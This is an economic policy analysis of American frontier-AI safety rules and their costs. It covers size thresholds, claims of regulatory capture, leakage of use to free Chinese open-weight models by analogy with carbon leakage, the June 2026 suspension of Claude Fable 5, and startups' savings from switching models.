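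French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, offer union representation, share profits and follow stricter rules on layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusual number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. The researchers' summary for Microeconomic Insights, *Why small isn’t always beautiful*, estimates that the rules act like a 2.3 percent tax on labour and reduce output by about 3.4 percent, mostly because French wages can't fall to offset the cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be about 1 percent.

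An earlier version of the study also estimated that workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained because they escaped the rules and could hire at lower wages. ITIF (2021), a technology think tank in Washington, describes related work by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen on more than 150,000 French firms. When their markets grew, firms just below the threshold innovated less, as measured by patents, than they would have without the threshold.

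Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, cast doubt on the French figures. The cluster at 49 employees appears in the headcounts that employers declare for tax purposes, but it disappears when researchers calculate firm size from social security records. Many employers had apparently declared too few workers, which carried little risk of punishment and could help them escape labour law. The true cost to the economy may therefore be smaller, because some firms that seemed to have stopped growing had kept growing and under-reported their headcount.

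A frontier developer is unlikely to hold its revenue at $499 million to save $10 million a year, and it would struggle to hide sales from its auditors and investors. Training compute is easier to understate, because California cannot check it from the outside. A developer could also stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations and lose little capability. If the French experience is a guide, regulators should worry more about the compute figures developers report than about companies that limit their growth.

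Federal drafts have set different size thresholds. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, even from the basic duties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A laboratory with billions from investors and no sales could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the act. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, dropped that exemption. It would require a yearly audit and a safety framework from developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

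For a company with exactly those figures, $10 million a year would be 20 percent of revenue but only 3 percent of its AI spending. Spending is probably the fairer comparison for a young laboratory funded by investors. Even so, the FRONTIER Act would apply to newcomers at a much earlier stage than the state laws do.

### Do laboratories back rules to keep rivals out?

A sceptic can make a good case that these rules favour the leading laboratories. SB 53 adds little to those laboratories' costs, but a growing rival may have to build a safety programme from scratch. Banks, hospitals and governments may then insist on audited suppliers, just as websites kept using Google after the GDPR. Free models would lose those customers too, even though no law applies to the models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied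 for licences for frontier developers and for export controls, which are easier to follow for companies that control access to their models.

The large laboratories have disagreed about frontier AI rules, which weakens the argument that the rules protect them from new competitors. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of California's rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York. If the rules kept newcomers out and cost incumbents nothing, Brockman would have had little reason to fund that campaign.

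ProMarket (2021) similarly argues that industries have opposed new regulation too often for Stigler's theory to explain how rules begin, though it may better explain what happens to them later. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate version of the theory, in which rules with real benefits can still weaken competition. Large drug companies bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. On this view, SB 53 could favour OpenAI even though nobody designed it to.

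In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in state law. David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

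Sacks has a point about the threshold. A May 2026 count by CSIS found that the lower threshold would have covered about six times as many models as the higher one. At DeepSeek's reported price, a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $17 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price will probably fall. Sacks also invests in startups, so he has a financial interest in the rules.

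Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it arguably made the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. He thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns and that the bill could block stronger regulation later. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that it soon promised changes.

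Both criticisms can be right, since a bill can cover many companies and ask little of each, but they imply different motives. Anthropic would want expensive duties if it aimed to shut out startups, and cheap ones if it aimed to head off stricter laws. Most of the criticism from safety advocates fits the second motive better. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) similarly argues that technology companies in general gain from less oversight and use the race with China to get it.

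Companies may also want a law because the alternative is unpredictable. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation came to regard his improvised controls as worse than anything Biden had proposed. This happened in June, the month the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models. A company that has lost customers overnight because of a government order has good reason to prefer written rules, even if those rules don't keep competitors out.

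Free foreign models are the biggest problem for the theory that laboratories want a barrier to entry. A rule can slow down an American rival that trains its own model and grows past the threshold, but the rival's customers can still choose a free model such as GLM-5.2. To gain much protection, the incumbents would also need limits on foreign weights, just as butter producers in Stigler's example wanted to suppress margarine. A laboratory's position on open models is therefore better evidence of its motives than its position on SB 53.

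In July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised a public letter defending them. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it opposed a ban. Masnick argues that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good.

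He has long criticized technology regulation, but the order of events supports his suspicion that the leading closed laboratories were not eager to defend their free competitors. It doesn't show why. Anthropic believes that powerful open models are dangerous and also competes with them, so it has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to support the same policy.

### American developers of open models

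American developers who publish their weights compete most directly with free Chinese models. When Meta releases a Llama model, hosts can serve it beside GLM-5.2 or Alibaba's Qwen. These developers can pass almost none of their compliance costs on to the model's users because they don't charge for the weights. Meta has to recover the cost of an audit from another business, as Nvidia can by selling chips, or bear it itself.

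Testing and documentation are manageable because a developer can finish them before release. AI Frontiers strongly favours open models but accepts that governments could require outside tests and a written explanation of the decision to publish. Liability for what other people later do with the weights is harder to manage, because an open developer cannot stop them and its exposure grows with every modified copy.

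A developer's liability for modified versions of its model can become large. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama. Suppose each version has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing harm for which a court orders the original developer to pay $50 million. Meta's expected cost would be $7 million a year, and it would rise as the model became more popular, without any matching income. More than 160,000 versions of Qwen were in circulation at the same time. A smaller Chinese laboratory such as Z.ai would nominally face the same risk, but an American court would have great difficulty collecting from it.

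Liability for a stranger's modifications is so far mostly a risk from proposed laws. SB 53 fines a developer only for its own failures, such as not following its published framework. The larger concern in AI Frontiers is bills and court decisions that would extend liability to later misuse, along with thresholds that act as a "regulatory cliff". In the EU, for example, an open model loses its exemptions when it enters the systemic-risk tier. A developer just below that line has a reason to stay there, unless the law offers some protection for crossing it.

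American companies had already started holding back their best models by the summer of 2025. OpenAI released the open GPT-OSS two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta delayed its largest Llama model and suggested that it might charge for its most advanced systems. Both companies mentioned uncertain risks, and AI Frontiers attributes the decisions to a climate of precaution. Commercial motives would also explain them, since a company that can sell its best model has little reason to give it away.

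When American developers withhold model weights, for whatever reason, they leave more of the market for free models to Chinese developers. If fear of liability stopped Meta from publishing a model, a startup that wanted open weights could download Alibaba's Qwen the same day, and American regulators would lose the one supplier of open weights that they could require to test its model before release.

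## How use moves to models outside the rules

A startup that downloads Qwen because Meta withheld a model has moved beyond the reach of American safety rules. Economists have studied this kind of shift, called leakage, mostly in climate policy. If Europe makes its cement producers pay for the carbon dioxide they emit and neighbouring countries do not, European kilns produce less and kilns across the border produce more. Part of the pollution then moves abroad, where each tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount.

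Most climate studies measure this with the ratio that Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, used to compare them:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the rule ÷ fall in emissions inside it

If European emissions fall by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 as a result, the leakage rate is 14 percent and global emissions fall by 86 tonnes. At 100 percent the rule does not reduce global emissions, and above that it increases them. Calculating the rate requires knowing emissions both with and without the rule. Nobody can observe both, so every estimate depends on a guess about one of them.

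### How a carbon price leaks

The most visible route is lost sales. A carbon price raises the cost of European cement, so builders buy imported cement instead. Over several years, companies may also move their investment, for example by closing a kiln in Spain and building the next one in Morocco.

Emissions can also move abroad through fuel prices. When Europe burns less coal, the world price falls, and power stations in countries without a carbon price burn more. This can happen even if no European company loses a customer.

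*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of 64 studies, describes two further effects. Leakage can reverse when companies under the rule develop cleaner methods and companies elsewhere copy them. Leakage can also happen inside a country if the rule exempts small firms, because production shifts to them.

### Forecasts and measurements

Most published leakage rates are forecasts from simulations. Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates from 25 studies and found an average of 14 percent for policies without charges on imports, with individual estimates from 2 to 41 percent. Rates were higher in simulations where buyers switched easily between domestic and foreign goods, and lower where more countries joined the policy. Chen and colleagues reviewed modelling studies whose estimates averaged 27 percent and ranged from slightly below zero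 to 90 percent.

Chen and colleagues found that the leakage rate estimated in these models drops by about 4.7 points for every extra ten percentage points of world emissions that a policy covers. In one study they reviewed, leakage through lost sales would fall from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the European effort.

Researchers who looked for leakage after the fact found much less of it. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, examined the carbon contained in Europe's traded goods and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled the three most reliable studies of trade and found an effect close to zero.

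The forecasts may be right about a strict policy but not the one Europe adopted. Governments gave vulnerable industries free permits for years, so the companies hardly paid the price that the simulations assumed. Energy was also a small part of many companies' costs, and some passed the added cost on to customers. But studies of past trade can't detect leakage that spreads through the whole world economy, for example through changes in coal prices.

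Investment is the exception, as four studies together show that companies under a carbon market put more of their new investment outside it. Most simulations leave this out because they are built on the assumption that capital doesn't move. China's regional pilot schemes had this effect although their carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne, so even a rule that costs companies little can influence where they build.

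Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, show how much exposure to imports can vary within one industry. Cement is heavy and expensive to move inland, so in 2006 imports supplied 65 percent of the market around Seattle and none of it around Denver or Dallas. The economists simulated a carbon price with a model estimated from 25 years of American data. In the simulation, some producers closed kilns or left the business, and imports took part of their sales on the coasts. When the economists held the number and size of kilns fixed, the same carbon price seemed to do little damage.

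Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, a summary of the study's final version, puts the best carbon tax at $15 a tonne in inland markets and $5 in coastal ones if a tonne of carbon dioxide does $45 of damage. Even the inland tax is far below $45 because a few producers dominate each region and already keep output low to hold prices up.

Banking is a closer comparison to AI than cement, since a loan costs nothing to ship. A capital requirement obliges a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, which is more expensive than borrowing. Between 1998 and 2007 the British regulator set a separate requirement for each bank, from 8 to 23 percent. It based the figure mainly on the bank's organisation and reporting, and much less on its recent lending, so the changes were almost an experiment. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*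 (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) found that banks lent less when their requirement rose. British branches of foreign banks, which answered to regulators in their home countries, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction.

Aiyar and colleagues expected the strongest leakage from these branches because, unlike overseas lenders, they were already in the country and knew the borrowers. American hosts such as Together and Fireworks are in a similar position. Their customers can use a Chinese model on an American server, under an American contract, without dealing with a Chinese company.

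### The same routes in AI

Sales can move faster in AI than in cement or banking, because a deployer can switch to GLM-5.2 in an afternoon and Z.ai doesn't have to build anything to serve that deployer.

Companies have less to gain by relocating to avoid AI rules than to avoid a carbon price. A carbon price applies where the kiln stands, so a company can escape it by building elsewhere. SB 53 does not limit its duties to companies in California, so a laboratory that moved to Dubai and still offered its model to Californians would gain little. Investors can still shift money to open-weight models, or to startups that adapt Kimi or Qwen and stay below the thresholds, which is AI's version of leakage to exempt firms.

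*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how Chinese developers responded to American restrictions. Around the dates of major measures, developers made an extra 0.143 copies per project per week of Chinese software projects related to language models, compared with an extra 0.012 for American projects. The measures were mostly controls on chip exports, which give Chinese laboratories a direct reason to work differently. A safety audit at OpenAI does not give them such a reason, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of safety rules.

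The equivalent of cheaper coal is cheaper computing power. If regulated developers sold fewer tokens, they would rent fewer chips, chip rents would fall, and hosts could cut the price of GLM-5.2. This effect was probably negligible in 2026 because demand was growing so quickly. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace for models, rose from 47 trillion tokens in late June to 210 trillion in late November.

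Leakage can also run in reverse, with safeguards spreading to models outside the rules. Anthropic has published the design of its cheaper filter against weapons questions, and a host could build something similar for the Chinese models it serves. But the host would save nothing by doing so, whereas foreign producers have a reason to copy a cleaner kiln because it often saves fuel.

Published weights also stay available after a rule changes. If Europe repealed its carbon price, cement importers would have to keep shipping to keep their customers, but a company that had switched to a downloaded model could keep using it at no extra cost. But users are less loyal to open models than this suggests. Daily use of GLM-5.1 on OpenRouter fell from 345 billion tokens to 67 billion within two days in June 2026, once its successor was available.

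The remaining quality gap, customers' habits, chip shortages and some buyers' distrust of Chinese suppliers all slow the movement. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention Chinese models in their papers, while American patents almost never do. They suspect that lawyers and purchasing departments discourage companies from admitting the use, so the patents probably understate it. LaunchLemonade, a platform for regulated industries, offers more direct evidence. Claude and ChatGPT are still its most used models, but GLM-5.2 has reached its top five, according to 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, a Chinese report on American companies' use of Chinese models.

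### The 18 days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government took a leading closed model off the market but did not restrict its free rivals. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then used it to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

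Anthropic closed both models to everyone instead of sorting customers by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but it now passed some security questions to Opus 4.8, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

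*Quantitative Analysis*, one analyst's study of OpenRouter data, concludes that Z.ai's GLM took Anthropic's customers during the suspension. The table uses the study's weekly figures. Anthropic's token counts for the first and third weeks are its share multiplied by the total.

| Week in June 2026 | All tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion | 0% |
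| 9–15, launch and suspension | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 5.95 trillion | 0% |
| 16–22, GLM-5.2 released | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| 23–29, still suspended | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.63 trillion | 6.7% |

GLM's zero share is misleading because the weekly shares match the volume of GLM-5.2 alone, while the analyst's own daily figures show about 63 billion tokens a day for GLM-5.1 in early June. With both versions included, GLM rose from about 1.3 percent in the second week to about 7.2 percent in the fourth. The size of the market is also uncertain. The Chinese newspaper report *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026) gives nearly the same volume for GLM-5.2 in late June, 2.11 trillion tokens, but a weekly total of 46.7 trillion, which puts GLM-5.2's share at 4.5 percent.

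Most of GLM's new use must have come from somewhere other than Anthropic. Between the second and fourth weeks, Anthropic's use fell by 0.32 trillion tokens while GLM's rose by about 1.9 trillion, which taken literally is an absurd leakage rate of roughly 600 percent. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7 percent of the growing market, it lost about 1 trillion tokens, only about half of GLM's gain. In the fourth week, with Fable 5 unavailable, Anthropic still handled about a fifth more tokens than it had before Fable 5 existed.

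GLM-5.2 was released four days after the suspension, so the daily figures separate the two events. On 13, 14 and 15 June, customers had lost Fable 5 and could not yet use GLM-5.2. Use of GLM-5.1 on those days was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its usual 63 billion, though two of the days were a weekend. On 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, combined use of the two versions jumped to 262 billion, and the next day it reached 600 billion. The new model drew people to GLM, and the suspension may have made it more attractive, but three days of data on a weaker predecessor can't show by how much.

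Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, interpret the release as a response to the order and date it to the following day. Z.ai can't have trained a model in a day, so the order could at most have influenced the timing of the release and its advertising, which promised access without borders.

American companies had also been moving to Chinese models for months. On OpenRouter, Chinese models handled more than 30 percent of American companies' tokens in every week from 8 February, compared with an average of 11 percent over the previous year. Lindy's switch to DeepSeek also came in June, but its aim was to save money. The trend continued after Fable 5 returned. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026) reports that Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion of the platform's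 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent, in the week to 22 November. The share in 宋's similar count for late June was about 44 percent.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. By the end of September it was handling 146 trillion tokens a week, but spending on all its models was only about $1.5 billion a year, according to research by the broker CLSA reported in 东方财富网's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026). Chinese models accounted for 65 percent of the tokens and 30 percent of the spending. The data leaves out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through Microsoft, and developers who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models are probably quicker to switch than a bank with a yearly contract.

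A suspension is also more extreme than a compliance cost, because customers could not keep Fable 5 at any price, whereas an audit might add a fraction of a percent to their bill. But these customers had little to lose. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything on it, and Opus 4.8 was an easy replacement.

According to Vercel, which provides tools for web developers, the number of its customers using GLM-5.2 grew about 80-fold in the model's first full week, while daily tokens grew about 27-fold. The average customer was therefore using only about a third as many tokens as before, which looks more like many companies trying a new model than a few moving their whole workload to it. A proper test would track companies' total AI spending, including direct contracts, before and after a rule that raised costs without removing a product. No published study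 appears to have done this.

### When leakage makes a rule harmful

The same amount of leakage from a safety rule can leave total harm much lower or slightly higher. Suppose people do 100 units of work a year on regulated models, with each unit causing one unit of harm on average, and that work on a foreign open-weight model causes three times as much harm per unit. A rule drives away five units of work. Four move to the foreign model and users give up on the fifth, so the leakage rate is 80 percent, far above the averages for climate rules. These figures are invented because tests of Chinese models' safeguards don't measure the harm people go on to do.

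total harm = 95 × harm per remaining unit + 4 × 3

If the rule halves the harm from each remaining unit, total harm falls from 100 to 47.5 + 12, or 59.5. If it cuts the harm per unit only to 0.95, total harm rises to 90.25 + 12, or 102.25.

The climate formula leads to the same conclusion when it counts harm instead of tonnes. Harm outside the rule rises by 12 in both cases. Harm inside falls by 52.5 in the first case, a leakage rate of 23 percent, and by 9.75 in the second, a rate of 123 percent. Branger and Quirion note that carbon leakage could in theory exceed 100 percent if foreign producers were dirty enough, but none of their estimates is close to that level. Leakage from an AI rule could exceed 100 percent more easily if the rule changed little about the regulated models but still annoyed their users enough to make them switch.

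With these assumptions the rule breaks even if it reduces harm per remaining unit by 7.4 percent. The general formula is:

reduction needed = share who leave × (leakage rate × harm multiple − 1) ÷ (1 − share who leave)

The harm multiple, here three, is how many times as much harm each unit of use does on the foreign model. The share of users who leave depends on the cost of the rule. Audits, staff and Anthropic's newer filter cost about 0.5 percent of revenue in the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion in revenue, while the older filter alone cost 9.5 percent. The table assumes that the developer passes the whole cost on to customers and that a 1 percent higher price reduces use by 1.4 percent, the highest estimate for closed models.

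| Rule | Units that leave, out of 100 | Reduction in harm per remaining unit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, staff and the newer filter | 0.7 | 1% |
| The example above | 5 | 7.4% |
| The older filter | 13 | 21% |

If only a third of the lost work reappeared elsewhere, as with British bank lending, and foreign models did three times as much harm for the same work, the harm they added would equal the harm the lost work had caused. Any improvement in the regulated models would then be a net gain. If 80 percent of the work reappeared, the rule could backfire only if foreign models were more than 1.25 times as harmful.

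In the example so far, the people who leave are average users. Deliberate misusers are likely to be among the first to leave, because the rule's filters are meant to stop them. Suppose misusers account for one of the 100 units of use and cause 50.5 units of harm, while each of the other 99 units causes 0.5, so total harm is still 100. The rule halves the harm from ordinary use. The misusers' unit leaves along with four ordinary units, and the misusers' unit and three of the ordinary ones move to the foreign model.

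The 95 units of use that stay now cause 23.75 units of harm, and the three ordinary units abroad cause 4.5. If the misusers do three times as much damage as before, they cause 151.5. Total harm is then about 180, whereas it would have fallen to 59.5 if the users who moved had been average. If the misusers do the same damage with either model, the total is about 79. The rule increases total harm once the foreign model makes the misusers more than about 1.4 times as destructive.

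There is good reason to expect a lower multiple, because the foreign model was already free before the rule and these people still used the closed one. A hacker who knew that GLM-5.3 would serve him better would have downloaded it already. He probably loses some capability or convenience by switching, so his multiple is more likely to be below one than to be three. The exceptions are people who looked for an alternative only after a filter blocked them, and then found one with no filter.

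By this argument the rule doesn't backfire, but there is also a limit to what it can achieve against misuse. Filters on closed models can take away only the advantage those models have over the best free one, which in hacking was about six or seven months of progress in October 2026. Any competent attacker can use GLM-5.3 for the tasks it can do, whatever the rules require of Anthropic, but the most dangerous abilities of the newest closed models don't become freely available until a free model catches up.

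### Does regulating at home help China?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that every obligation placed on American companies helps Chinese ones. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* makes this case against European and other foreign rules, but the reasoning would apply equally to California's. ITIF argues that paperwork takes engineers' time away from improving models, while Chinese competitors have no comparable burden at home.

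Its leading example is the 590,000 hours of engineering that Meta spent on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. At $148 an hour, the consultants' rate used earlier, that comes to $87 million, or about 0.05 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. This cost is also fixed, so it gives Meta's customers no reason to leave.

ITIF also cites a RAND study that found Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. The increase was large, but a new product caused it. The gains were biggest in developing countries, where European law mostly doesn't apply.

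ITIF is more persuasive on delay. Microsoft launched its AI assistant late in Europe because it was unsure what the Digital Markets Act required, and customers who can't buy one product have to use another. A 30-day review before release could also push customers to other products, much more strongly than an audit fee would.

Abiri, by contrast, argues that countries gain nothing by giving up safety rules for speed. He writes that American models' lead over Chinese ones shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards gives up something lasting for a short-lived advantage. He also thinks that rules slow companies down very little. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD.

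The two halves of his argument are in tension. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, a lead is worth less, but customers can also switch to those models more easily. Much of the research he cites for his claim that rules cost little is about environmental regulation, where foreign substitutes have to be shipped rather than downloaded.

Prices support his view more than that research does. A rule that raised prices by 0.5 percent would have added 15 cents to OpenAI's $30 price in mid-2026, when GLM-5.2 was already more than $25 cheaper. Customers who accept that gap are unlikely to leave over another 15 cents, and the rest already have a reason to leave without the rule.

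Graylin and Rosenwasser think that Washington has confused regulating its companies with cutting off their customers. The June order showed foreign governments and businesses that they can lose access to an American model overnight. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. A published audit requirement doesn't create that risk, because a customer in Singapore can keep using the model during the audit.

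They also dispute the idea that Chinese companies are free of rules. In China, every AI service open to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. That weakens the claim that American rules restrict American companies while their Chinese rivals go unregulated. But the Chinese rules do little to prevent leakage, because they apply only to services offered in China. An insurer in Manhattan can run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without anyone having to register it.

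## Companies that build products on free foreign models

Lindy, an assistant startup, switched from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. The American frontier rules impose duties on Anthropic, its former supplier, but not on Lindy or the host that now runs DeepSeek's model for it. Lindy can therefore use a capable model without helping to pay for any developer's audits, although the rules account for very little of what it saved by switching.

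### What hosts charge and what closed developers can charge

Competition among hosts pushes the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of the computing needed to run it. In July 2026 a million output tokens cost $0.87 with DeepSeek V4 and $50 with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). In late August Z.ai priced a small new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at $0.50.

DeepSeek's own price is probably still well above its costs. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, cites a report that DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026. At that margin, serving customers cost about 17 cents per dollar of revenue. This may be because other hosts have higher costs than DeepSeek, or because its customers don't shop around.

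Prices for closed models rose in spring 2026 even as free models improved, which suggests that free models don't tightly limit those prices. According to The Decoder, OpenAI charged up to 92 percent more for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 cost significantly more than its predecessor. Ramp, a company that helps businesses manage their spending, had seen no broad price cuts by the summer, its economist Ara Kharazian wrote in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

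There may be a limit to what businesses will pay for top models, and Kharazian concludes in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that Fable 5 has reached it. In its first month or so, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on its models. But Anthropic's own cheaper models made up the other 94 percent of those tokens, so they limited Fable 5's sales at least as much as DeepSeek did.

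### Lindy's bill

Flo Crivello, Lindy's founder, told NPR that Anthropic had been the company's largest expense, ahead of payroll for more than two dozen employees (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). He said that DeepSeek V4 was "just 10x cheaper" and that moving all of Lindy's traffic to it had saved millions of dollars.

Lindy's engineers report in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* (Škvorc, 2026) that the company moved most of its traffic to V4 Flash, a version of DeepSeek V4. Claude Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or a task needs it. Costs fell by about 90 percent on the traffic that moved.

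Crivello did not tell NPR how large the bill was. If it were $4 million a year, slightly more than the pay of 25 people at $150,000 each, moving all the work would cut it to $400,000 and save $3.6 million a year.

Switching models also took work. Lindy replayed real tasks on several models and found that the same model could score differently depending on the host. Škvorc suspects that some hosts were running compressed versions. Kimi K2.5 did well in these tests but failed as soon as a small group of users tried it. One of them said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. After choosing DeepSeek, the engineers rewrote their prompts, switched users over gradually and watched for weeks to see whether people stopped using the product.

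Suppose this work took two engineers two months, at $250,000 a year each. It would cost about $83,000, which Lindy would recover in a little over eight days. The median business in Ramp's data spent $10.59 per employee on AI in June 2026. At that rate, a company of 100 people would spend about $12,700 a year. If it did the same work to cut its bill by 90 percent, it would need more than seven years to recover the cost. The gain from free models therefore goes mainly to companies that use a lot of AI.

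### Why the cost of a task falls less than the price of a token

A cheaper model may use more tokens on the same task, fail more often and need more checking. The cost of a finished task is:

cost per finished task = (tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The table uses invented figures. The closed model uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 95 percent of the time, while the free one uses 150,000 tokens and succeeds 80 percent of the time.

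| What the buyer counts | Closed model | Free model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens | $15 | $1 | 93% |
| One attempt | $1.50 | $0.15 | 90% |
| One success | $1.58 | $0.19 | 88% |
| One success, with $0.50 of staff time to check each attempt | $2.11 | $0.81 | 61% |

Checking a free model's answers reduces the saving most, because it costs the same whichever model did the work. A company that has to read every answer saves much less with a free model than one that sends routine emails.

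Measured savings also vary. Pixelmind AI (2026), summarising tests by CNBC, reports that one standard evaluation cost $4,811 with Claude, $1,071 with DeepSeek and $948 with Kimi, a saving of about 80 percent with either of the latter two. In the comparison of Kimi K3 with GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier, the saving was 29 percent.

Jon Gordner, who runs Comment.io, a startup that makes a writing tool for programmers, has stayed with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his team has to spend two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. Three weeks of work by an engineer who earns $250,000 a year costs about $14,000, which could easily exceed a young company's whole AI bill. Gordner also buys tokens through monthly subscriptions that he thinks the American labs sell at a loss, and he expects to look at Chinese models when the discounts end.

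### How much of the gain comes from safety rules

If audits, staff and a cheap filter added 0.5 percent to Anthropic's prices, a startup that spends $4 million a year on Claude would pay $20,000 more. A startup that had already moved to DeepSeek would pay $400,000 with or without the rule. The rule would only widen its cost advantage over a rival still using Claude, from $3.6 million to $3.62 million.

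Even if the rule required the older, more expensive filter and raised prices by 9.5 percent, the advantage would grow by $380,000, to $3.98 million, and the rule would account for less than a tenth of it. These figures assume that Anthropic passes on the whole cost. If free models force it to absorb some, the rival pays less and the advantage is smaller.

Most companies that use free models also buy closed ones, so they would pay part of the cost of the rule. If a startup kept a quarter of its work on Claude, its Claude bill would be $1 million, and the 0.5 percent increase would add $5,000.

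Some of the gain has little to do with price. A company can retrain an open-weight model on its own data, which closed developers allow only within limits. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters built a document-review model from Alibaba's Qwen for work that Claude used to do. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers and counts OpenAI among its investors, built its own model from Kimi K3. By Harvey's own account, that model beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Both companies would have had the same reasons to do this even if no government had regulated AI.

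### How many companies rely on Chinese models

Estimates of how much companies rely on these models differ widely because they count different things. Ramp counts what businesses pay, and its *Inside the rapidly growing, and surprisingly narrow, AI infrastructure market* (2026) compares spending on companies that host models with spending on developers of closed models. OpenRouter and Vercel count the tokens that pass through their systems, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports Vercel's figures. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts downloads from Hugging Face.

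| Period | What was counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter (Aubakirova and colleagues) | Chinese open models averaged 13%, and neared 30% in some weeks |
| October to December 2025 | Spending by Ramp's customers (Ramp) | $260 million on hosts and rented chips, $430 million on closed developers |
| Up to March 2026 | All downloads since November 2023 (*The ATOM Report*) | Chinese models more than 400 million ahead of American ones |
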